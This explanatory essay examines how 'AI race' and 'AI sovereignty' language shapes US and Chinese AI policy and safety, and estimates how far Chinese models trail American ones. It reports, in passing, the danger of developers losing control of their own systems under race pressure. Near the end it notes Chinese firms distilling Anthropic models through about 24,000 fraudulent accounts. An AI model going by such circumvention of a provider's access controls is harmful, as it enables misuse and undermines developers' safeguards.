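# AI sovereignty and the US–China race: how the language of competition affects AI safety

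## What do a race, American leadership and AI sovereignty mean?

"The AI race" is a common name for the competition between the United States and China to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). American politicians of both parties and many AI companies use the phrase. In a July 2025 speech, President Trump said of the race that "America is going to win it", as Axios reported in *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). Governments that depend on American or Chinese suppliers more often speak of AI sovereignty, a state's ability to build, run or control the AI it depends on without another state's permission. Both ways of talking matter for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Safety testing and legislation take time, and a country that believes it is racing has a reason to resent the delay.

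The dispute mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier developers, the companies that build these models, include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They need compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. American policy affects Chinese developers most directly by restricting their access to compute through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making tools or other technology to named countries.

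### What a frame does

Describing AI development as a race, rather than as an industry, a branch of science or a public hazard, is a choice of frame. In *Framing* (2015, first published in 1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman defines framing as making some aspects of a situation more prominent, so that the audience leans towards a particular problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news, in which civil wars abroad were the problem, communist rebels the cause, godless aggression the judgement, and American support for the other side the remedy. The AI race frame has the same four parts. The problem is that China is catching up, the cause is American self-restraint, the judgement is that an authoritarian victory would be bad for the world, and the remedy is for the United States to develop AI faster.

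Entman illustrates the power of wording with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain programme. A second experiment described the same options in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain programme, although every option saves 200 lives on average.

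Frames also shape debate by leaving options out. Entman recounts that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news coverage offered two options, war now or sanctions followed by war. Critics who favoured a negotiated settlement between Iraq and Kuwait were outside the acceptable debate and had little chance of influencing policy. Caution in AI could be shut out in a similar way. If a developer wants three more months to test a model, the delay is an ordinary precaution when the subject is product safety, but it looks like losing three months to a rival when the subject is a race.

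Competitive framing means presenting AI decisions mainly as moves in a contest between countries, with a winner and a loser. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a wider definition that included contests between companies when they searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019. They found that most writers and speakers invoked competition to explain the state of the world, while others wanted to motivate change or criticise the frame. In the United States, the people who most often invoked competition to motivate change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

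### Where the finish line is

People who agree that America must win the AI race often have different ideas of what winning means, without realizing it. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by the security scholars Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, counts five contests between the United States and China. One is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries should want to avoid. Winning means something different in each of the other four.

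The most dramatic goal is to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Those who treat AGI as the finish line usually have recursive self-improvement in mind, where AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. That process might turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to give the leading country lasting dominance over all rivals. But it may be hard to tell which country is first. Max Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of AGI and that it may arrive gradually, whereas the moon landing gave the space race a moment everyone could see. Kahl and Mitre add that leading Chinese models trail American ones by only months, and that being first may not prove decisive as frontier models become easier to obtain.

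Military advantage depends on how quickly armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI models, so a country could have the best model and still lose the military race. Kahl and Mitre think this might happen to the United States, because its procurement is slow and its security agencies lack early access to the latest systems, while the Chinese state pushes civilian technology into military use.

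A third way to win the race is to adopt AI across the economy, with success measured by productivity in factories, hospitals and offices. Kahl and Mitre say American companies excel in software, but China leads the world in installing industrial robots.

The last finish line is world market share. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." This stack is the package of US chips, cloud services, models and software that American companies and officials offer to other countries. James Lewis, a technology policy scholar writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), considers revenue and market share the most reliable measures, because he sees AI as mostly a business competition and thinks the arms-race comparison is lazy. He warns that so many statistics are available that people can support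 any story about who is ahead by choosing carefully among them. A claim that a country leads in AI therefore means little unless the speaker specifies whether the lead is in model capability, computing power, adoption or market share.

A policy can help the United States in one kind of race and hurt it in another. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) encourages American developers to release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, partly because such models could become global standards. Free downloads help with market share, but they also let any laboratory in China study the model and build on it, so the same release may shrink an American lead in capability. In the same plan, the White House says it wants to stop adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment".

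### Leadership, dominance and ceding

Leadership can mean being ahead of others or guiding them, and American officials have used the word both ways. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), President Biden wrote that the country must lead the development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". He proposed to measure success by America's influence on global norms as well as its lead in technology. Trump's officials put more weight on being ahead. In the Action Plan, they argue that the private sector must be free of red tape for the country to "maintain global leadership in AI".

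"Dominance" is a stronger word than "leadership", since a leader may have a close rival but a dominant country has no rival able to contest its position. The Action Plan opens with "a race to achieve global dominance", and its epigraph, from Trump, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. Taken literally, that is close to a decisive strategic advantage, but the plan ties victory to having the largest AI ecosystem and setting the world's standards, which sounds more like commercial supremacy.

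To "cede" leadership is to give up something one already holds. The word implies that the United States is ahead and would fall behind by its own choice, so a pause for testing and a failure to invest start to look alike. But in a 2024 White House memorandum, Biden warned of "ceding the United States' technological edge" if the government failed to use AI with "responsible speed" or failed to ensure that American AI is safe. None of these passages gives a number for how far ahead a leader must be, so any narrowing of the gap can be described as a defeat.

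For *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, RAND asked Americans to rate the importance of US dominance in AI from 0 to 10. Its researchers concluded that public opinion broadly matches the White House's picture of a race.

### Three uses of AI sovereignty

"AI sovereignty" is an even vaguer term. In *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (Stanford HAI, 2026), Juan Pava and three colleagues trace the vagueness to older debates about internet, data and digital sovereignty, in which governments never settled on a definition. This helped democracies build broad coalitions and let authoritarian states describe censorship in respectable terms.

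In the strictest sense, AI sovereignty means that a country produces every layer of its AI itself, from electricity and chips to models and applications. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) call this practically impossible in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. Chatham House, a London think tank, says the same even of the United States and China in a paper on middle powers, because their supply chains are too entangled.

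AI sovereignty can also mean control over foreign suppliers, a more attainable goal. A government buys from abroad but keeps enough control over data, operations and law to change suppliers, or to continue if one withdraws. Brookings (2026) calls this "managed interdependence" and recommends that governments map their dependencies layer by layer, spread purchases among several partners and insist on technical standards that make switching possible. Stanford HAI objects that this can give false comfort because vendors keep strategic leverage.

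Sovereignty can also mean national power. Chatham House describes governments' sovereign AI strategies as attempts to gain leverage over a technology they expect to shape competitiveness and security. A state that uses the word this way wants a stronger position in the world, and its language can be hard to distinguish from American talk of leadership.

American officials also use the word "sovereignty". Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told other governments in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that real AI sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology". He called complete self-containment unrealistic for any country and offered the American stack as the way to independence: "They build it; it's yours." Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) responds that partner countries decide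 how to configure and govern the systems, but the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud services remain American in origin or under American control. A data centre on Indian soil that needs an American licence for its next shipment of chips could meet Kratsios's definition of sovereignty, but not a stricter definition under which the owner must not need another state's permission.

### How competitive framing could affect safety

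An actual race and talk of a race could each do harm without the other. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh assess the dangers of each separately, and these dangers include the incentive to cut corners. Talk of a race can also start one, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. China does not obviously behave in public as if it were trying to build it first, but it may feel compelled to try if the American story of a race takes hold.

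Competitive framing could speed up AI development, leaving developers less time to test and governments less time to make rules. It could also lead a company to shorten its tests or loosen its frontier safety framework, the published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. A government might reject new rules or seek preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Gilad Abiri, 2025) calls the reasoning behind such choices the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight could. Abiri thinks this belief is false because rivals close technical gaps within months, while the lost safeguards are not recovered. The opposite policy is pacing, which means deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to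 use AI. Supporters of an American lead can answer that haste is worth its risks if the alternative is a less careful country leading. Biden's White House made a related claim, that American leadership lets like-minded countries work together against misuse and accidents.

Distortion moves attention towards some risks and away from others. CSET objects that talk of an arms race hides which applications of AI deserve priority. In the Action Plan, the White House directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and backdoors. Those tests may well be worth running, but critics who allege distortion argue that a danger with no foreign culprit, such as an American company losing control of its own system, gets less attention than it deserves. To prove this, they need an independent estimate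 of how much attention each risk deserves, and people disagree about that for reasons unrelated to China.

The third effect, promotion, works in safety's favour, because a measure can pass when its backers sell it as a way to beat a rival. The China scholar Samm Sacks told Transformer for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Biden's memorandum justified safety testing as essential to preserving American leadership. Trump's officials reject much of Biden's approach, but they still want CAISI to test American frontier models for help with cyberattacks and weapons, arguing that these models show what adversaries will soon have. In an analysis of AI ethics and national rankings, Chatham House identified a weakness of promotion, which is that ethical principles may become a means of getting ahead. A safeguard justified by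 its usefulness in a race becomes vulnerable once somebody argues that it slows the country down.

### What would count as evidence

People's stated reasons are the easiest evidence to find and the weakest. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced anyone. Politicians often choose an argument because they expect it to persuade, and they may use a frame to justify a decision they have already made. Lewis regards declarations of an arms race as mostly a tool for demanding money, attacking incumbents or seeking measures against perceived risks. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that industry cites the race with China to resist antitrust and privacy rules, which companies have commercial reasons to oppose anyway. Private statements deserve somewhat more weight because the speaker has less of an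 audience to persuade.

Comparing dates helps identify justifications made after the fact. Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day in office in January 2025. In the Action Plan of July 2025, the White House explained the repeal by the need to innovate faster than competitors. This later explanation cannot show why Trump acted in January. Evidence of his motives would have to come from what he and his advisers said and did before the repeal. Even when a decision closely follows increased talk of a race, it may have another cause from the same weeks, such as an election or a rival's product launch.

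Comparing cases with and without the national race frame can separate some of these causes. The most important one to rule out is ordinary business rivalry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the existing race to AGI is mainly between companies headquartered in the United States. A developer that cuts testing short may be worried about a domestic competitor. If developers hurry just as much when nobody mentions China, the national frame explains little of the haste. If legislators accept a safety rule for one industry but reject a similar rule for AI after hearing about China, the frame looks more influential, though the industries will differ in other ways.

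Experiments are the cleanest test of whether a message changes people's views, because researchers assign the message at random. In a survey experiment for GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Americans read different messages about an arms race with China and then gave their views on policy. Most of the messages barely changed their preferences, but agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27% among those who read one of them. This shows that wording can matter and need not push people towards competition. But the respondents were members of the public reading a short text, and officials who have heard the argument for years may be harder to persuade, or may already have been persuaded.

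## How did staying ahead of China become a goal of American AI policy?

Many officials in Washington first heard in 2017 that the United States might lose an AI race. That July, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American commentators called the plan a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957.

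Lis Siegel, an Oxford researcher who studies the origins of the AI race narrative, thinks many Americans misread the plan. Siegel told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that China saw itself as an underdog at the time, and that the document was a "dreamy shopping list" that said little about how to carry it out. Provinces competed with one another for central funding, so the effort was less centralised than it looked from abroad. Translation added to the alarm because Chinese has no articles, and an English translator had to decide whether China hoped to be "a" leading AI power or "the" leading one. Some readers also took a phrase in a passage on basic research to mean AGI, when it probably referred to general-purpose models. Siegel does not claim to know which translation is right, and on either reading the Chinese government wanted to be among the leaders in AI.

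American technology companies were soon citing China in their own requests. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that his company could keep up. Transformer, which recounts the episode from a New Yorker article, adds that one official came to see the claim as a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI prepares training data and sells to the military, wanted a larger Pentagon budget for AI and told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request grew from about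 $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022.

### Schmidt's commission

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did more than anyone to turn these warnings into official advice. According to Siegel, Schmidt had once doubted China's prospects but changed his mind around the time of the 2017 plan. He was already on a Pentagon advisory board when he began saying publicly that China was winning. He then suggested a national commission on the subject. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis wrote a letter in support, and Schmidt became the commission's chairman.

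The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned in its 2021 final report that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked the government to spend more on AI research, multiply Pentagon spending on AI by five, work more closely with commercial AI companies and tighten export controls on chip-making equipment. Schmidt (2022) later added the economic argument that long-term national competitiveness was at stake in a commercial contest among companies based mostly in the United States and China.

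In their report, the commissioners called the concentration of AI in a few companies a threat to American competitiveness, because start-ups could not afford the computing power. Despite Schmidt's background, then, the report does not quite read as lobbying for large technology companies. The AI Now Institute acknowledges that the commissioners raised this concern but thinks little came of it. When the commission closed in October 2021, its leaders founded a privately funded successor with the same stated goals, the Special Competitive Studies Project. They modeled it on a Cold War study project that the Rockefellers had backed in 1956.

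### From Biden to Trump

The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Transformer, citing reporting by WIRED, traces the restrictions to several officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had worked for Schmidt's commission and had earlier researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford. So at least some of the people who wanted to hold China back came to the subject through concern about catastrophe rather than through trade or defence contracting.

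After ChatGPT, more of Biden's senior staff came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that all their background conversations with Biden's top officials came back to China. Tarun Chhabra, who had advised Biden on technology, still defends the policy in these terms, saying in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that without the chip controls "we'd be in a much tighter race today".

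In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts. The Manhattan Project was a secret government effort to build the atomic bomb before Germany did, so the comparison implied a publicly funded, centrally directed program to build a weapon.

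The day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Wang took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Trump had already repealed Biden's AI order. On the day of the repeal, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 proved Trump right to repeal the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But Trump had promised the repeal during the campaign, according to Responsible Statecraft, so R1 cannot have prompted it.

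Trump's advisers still treated AI as a race but changed its goal. Several of them doubted that AGI was close, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea "a distraction". Winning therefore came to mean spreading American chips, models and standards as widely as possible, rather than reaching AGI first. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke observe that the zero-sum language remained after the goal changed. Trump was still using it in September 2026, when he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

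### The case for keeping the lead

The argument for American leadership in AI begins with what advanced AI might do for whoever controls it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei described the AI he expected within a few years as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", able to do anything a person can do on a computer. An authoritarian government with such AI could design weapons, break into foreign networks and watch its own citizens at very little cost. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it develops this AI first.

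The country that leads in AI may also be able to set the rules. Countries that build on American technology inherit American technical standards, and perhaps some American political habits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has gone further, writing that the real threat to AI safety is letting any other nation "set the global standard".

Finally, supporters doubt that China would stop if the United States did. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China has a long record of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their burdens. If that pattern holds, American restraint would let China take the lead without giving anything up. Trade is an imperfect guide, since a government may cheat on tariffs and still be cautious about a technology it fears losing control of. But relying on such caution would be a large risk.

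Amodei, Sacks and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, all want America to stay ahead of China, but for different reasons. In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing power and energy supply. He also argued that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to make its systems safe at the most dangerous moment, while a country only weeks ahead cannot.

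Amodei shares the belief that powerful AI is near but puts more weight on alliances. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he proposed an "entente" in which democracies would build AI quickly, deny rivals chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for joining them. Countries that refused would face a coalition with a superior military. DeepSeek's R1 model strengthened his conviction. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that its low cost fit existing trends, but that he was worried to see a Chinese company match American engineering for the first time.

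Sacks judges the race by how much of the world uses American technology, so he would rather have Chinese developers depend on American chips than push them to make their own. That is nearly the opposite of Amodei's policy. The disagreement stems from different expectations about AGI. If AGI arrives slowly or gives its owner no special power, much of the urgency in Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's arguments disappears, while Sacks's goal of market share still makes sense. But losing market share is a commercial setback that countries recover from. Talk of "dominance" can make Sacks's policies seem to have the same stakes as the race Aschenbrenner describes.

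### From a better model to domination

Critics object that supporters more often assert than show that a better model would give a country power over others. A model is software, and a government must still build the weapons, train the soldiers and reorganise the factories. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country with superintelligence would struggle to overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures, such as hiding submarines and mobile missiles. Other sceptics expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it can be decisive. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, doubts that there is any "race with a clear end point" and would judge countries by how well they use AI.

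Supporters can reply that a small lead matters more when technology advances faster. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two researchers on the long-term effects of AI, think continued scaling would probably produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of normal progress. Aschenbrenner's historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps two or three decades destroyed a large Iraqi army while suffering few losses. The example supports his case less than it seems to, because the leading country would need to be two or three years ahead to match that advantage at ten times the normal pace, and because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

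A better reply is that even a modest chance that the first country to build superintelligence could rule the others for good gives a government reason to go to great lengths to keep an authoritarian state from being first. This reasoning is hard to dismiss, but it applies equally to the chance that hurried developers lose control of their own systems. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and two co-authors argue that racing increases that danger. They add that the United States might race and lose, and that fear of a sudden Chinese or American breakthrough could make both governments quicker to attack in a crisis. The argument therefore depends on which danger is greater and how much racing changes each, and both sides are relying on judgement rather than measurement.

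### Counting the frame

If the 2017 plan alarmed Americans, we might expect news coverage to have turned sharply towards competition afterwards. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a CSET study, has the largest count of such coverage. The researchers searched 7.9 million English-language articles published between 2012 and 2020 by 325 American news, newswire and trade sources, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then identified four frames by searching for words and phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik" or "rivalry" close to a mention of AI.

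| Frame | What it describes | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Year of largest share of AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | AI development as a race between governments or companies | 1,702 | 728 | 2015 |
| World Without Work | AI replacing human labour | 688 | 301 | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI creating enormous wealth | 670 | 337 | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | Weapons that choose targets without human supervision | 480 | 96 | 2015 |

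Competition was by far the most common of the four frames, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. But more than 97% of the articles about AI used none of the four. As a share of AI articles, competition peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan, then fell and levelled off. The number of competition articles rose mostly because there were more articles about AI.

These figures are also limited as evidence about China. As in CSET's smaller study, the competition frame included rivalry between companies, and AI companies made up 36% of the organisations mentioned in those articles, compared with 1.4% for foreign governments. About 30% of the uses came from three services that distribute press releases, in which companies may well boast of beating competitors. The database also lacked *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*. The count shows that competitive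 language was common in public discussion of AI, but not how much of that language concerned a contest between nations.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She found three recurring beliefs, one of which was "AI nationalism", the idea that American companies are building technology that carries the country's values and interests. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead", and the head of a deepfake-detection company cautioned senators against adopting Chinese-style regulation.

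Leach identifies themes rather than counting mentions of China, so her study cannot show whether the argument was becoming more common. She believes senators adopted it from industry, but her examples do not show that industry made it first. Senator Chris Coons raised the contest between Chinese and democratic values at the first hearing, before Dally appeared at the third and the deepfake executive at the fifth.

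In 2025, when the Trump administration invited comments on its coming AI Action Plan, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal, according to Transformer. The company cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Some of these proposals have an obvious connection to national competition, but the copyright proposal would also have saved OpenAI money regardless of competition with China.

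### Interest and belief

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 working paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and the journalist who wrote the Transformer article, is the most detailed study of how industry has used the argument. The paper argues that technology companies have used the China race to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction".

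There is good evidence that companies have found the argument useful. Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 testimony, which a photographer captured, included the reply that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". Three years later, twelve former defence and intelligence officials wrote to Congress that antitrust bills could hurt America in its technology contest with China. *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations with links to large technology companies or funding from them. The investor Marc Andreessen says that policymakers who favour AI regulation change their tone when he brings up China. Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". However, Andreessen is inferring the argument's effect from his own conversations and Hashim from lobbyists' tactics, and Andreessen has reason to overrate his own persuasiveness.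 The AI Now Institute later said that companies had moved from resisting rules to seeking subsidies and other state support in the name of the race.

It is harder to say how many of these people believe what they say. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres. He profits if others accept his thesis, but he may also have invested because he believes it. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", although Nvidia, which wanted to sell them, was a major investor in Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). His willingness to offend an investor suggests he means it, but the restrictions he wants would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, since it would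 earn money from the sales.

A stronger test would be whether companies cite China in support of policies that hurt them, but the public record offers few clear cases. A company's view of what the race requires usually matches its business plan, which is a reason to discount its testimony but not to assume it is lying. The argument also had support from outside the industry. Siegel points out that the trade war was already souring relations in 2017 and that no one or two people created the story. Even *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, an early warning about race rhetoric, acknowledged in 2018 that the rhetoric reflected real changes in the strategies of governments and companies.

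People who spread the idea and people who criticise it also share a funder. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where the article's author works. The same foundation funded CSET and RAND, which Transformer lists among the apparent influences on Biden's policy. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Trump's advisers have different connections. Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, and Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI.

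The story may have spread more easily because it suited an old prejudice. In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), the scholar Kerry McInerney argues that American talk of an AI arms race draws on anti-Chinese racial rhetoric, including the notion of a clash between Chinese and Western civilisations. Siegel similarly criticises commentators who treat China as a single actor with a single plan, and so overlook the officials and provinces that are slow to carry it out. These criticisms are a reason to ask for evidence about particular Chinese institutions whenever someone explains the race by what "the Chinese" want. They do not show that the Chinese government is harmless, and a person can fear what the Communist Party would do with advanced AI without holding any view about Chinese people.

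### The missile gap

Americans have feared a rival's technological lead before and been wrong. After Sputnik, politicians and some intelligence analysts warned that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By late 1961, American intelligence had concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviets had no more than about 25 launchers for such missiles, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy's administration still expanded the American missile force.

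*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) finds many grounds for challenging comparisons between AI and the Cold War. The comparison with the missile gap holds only in part. It fits best when someone claims that China is already ahead, as Schmidt has done more than once. At a Harvard forum in November 2024, he said the United States was falling behind (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). The comparison fits Amodei less well, because he says America is years ahead in chipmaking and fears that it will give up that advantage.

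Analysts could settle the question of the missile gap by counting launchers in photographs, but they may not be able to settle an AI gap the same way. As Rendall and his co-authors note, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

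## Are the United States and China racing, and how large is the American lead?

Most 2026 estimates put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones, and American compute at seven to ten times China's. China does better in adoption, where it leads by some measures. Chinese companies are competing with American ones, and several say they want to build AGI. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is trying to build AGI as fast as it can, which is the race many people in Washington have in mind.

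### From test scores to months

Analysts compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A difference of 30 points means little to anyone outside the field, so analysts convert it into time by finding the date when a leading model first reached the trailing model's score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight models and the leading models with an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best model then available to the public, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

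The size of the gap depends on the day the analyst picks. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 days over the next 29 days only because nobody released a better open-weight model. The gap is the age of the American model that Kimi has matched, and it does not predict how long a Chinese developer will need to reach 368.

Raschka compares open-weight models with closed ones (which customers can use only through a service), rather than Chinese models with American ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads the United States by about three months in open-weight models. Counting from the day the weights came out also makes Moonshot look a little slower than it was, because the company released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably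 to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and published the weights only in November.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds on its own index that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. A gap in points does not convert neatly into months because frontier scores rise in jumps, and the lag depends on which closed model first reached a given score.

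The scores are uncertain. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, a score of 151.6, with a plausible range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes Epoch's central estimates for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Some errors probably affect all models alike, which would make the ranking more reliable than the range suggests, but a difference of a few weeks is too small to support much of a conclusion.

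The gap also varies by skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch's Barry found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The AI Security Institute estimated the gap in July at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and thinks it has broadly held since then. In the institute's latest tests, which gave models long hacking tasks on simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as an Anthropic model from June.

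Public benchmarks may make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests anyone can download and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, which makes their models look better than they are. The private tests may also cover different skills, so training on the questions may not explain the whole difference.

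A lag in months can be converted into a difference in the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Using data on task length, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. In 4.4 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.74 (2^(4.4/5.5)), so if the best open model can do a seven-hour task, the best closed one can do a task of about twelve hours.

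Older benchmarks cannot show leads in newer abilities. On one set of four benchmarks, the research firm SemiAnalysis gives GPT-3.5 Turbo a score of 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2, the main open rival of its day, 39.9. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on the same scale, close to GPT-4o's 95.5. Open models had caught up on those tasks, but the scale sets the best result at 100, which left little room to measure what else the leading model could do.

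### Secrets and copies

Outsiders can score only the models they can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the published scores earlier with private models, and Epoch's data list an unreleased Google DeepMind mathematics system but give no score for it. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, but if American companies hold theirs back for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is larger than the published one.

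Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes these figures even harder to interpret. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had carried out more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A Chinese model that trails by three months with this help might trail by more without it. Although the benchmark gap measures how quickly Chinese developers can follow American ones, it is poor evidence of how quickly they could advance on their own.

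In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed rivals that the approach worked, so they could direct their own research towards it. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months later. The law professors Arbel and Tokson conclude that when the leader speeds up, it often causes its competitors to speed up too.

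Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought thinks the American lead in models is "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights or the ideas behind it.

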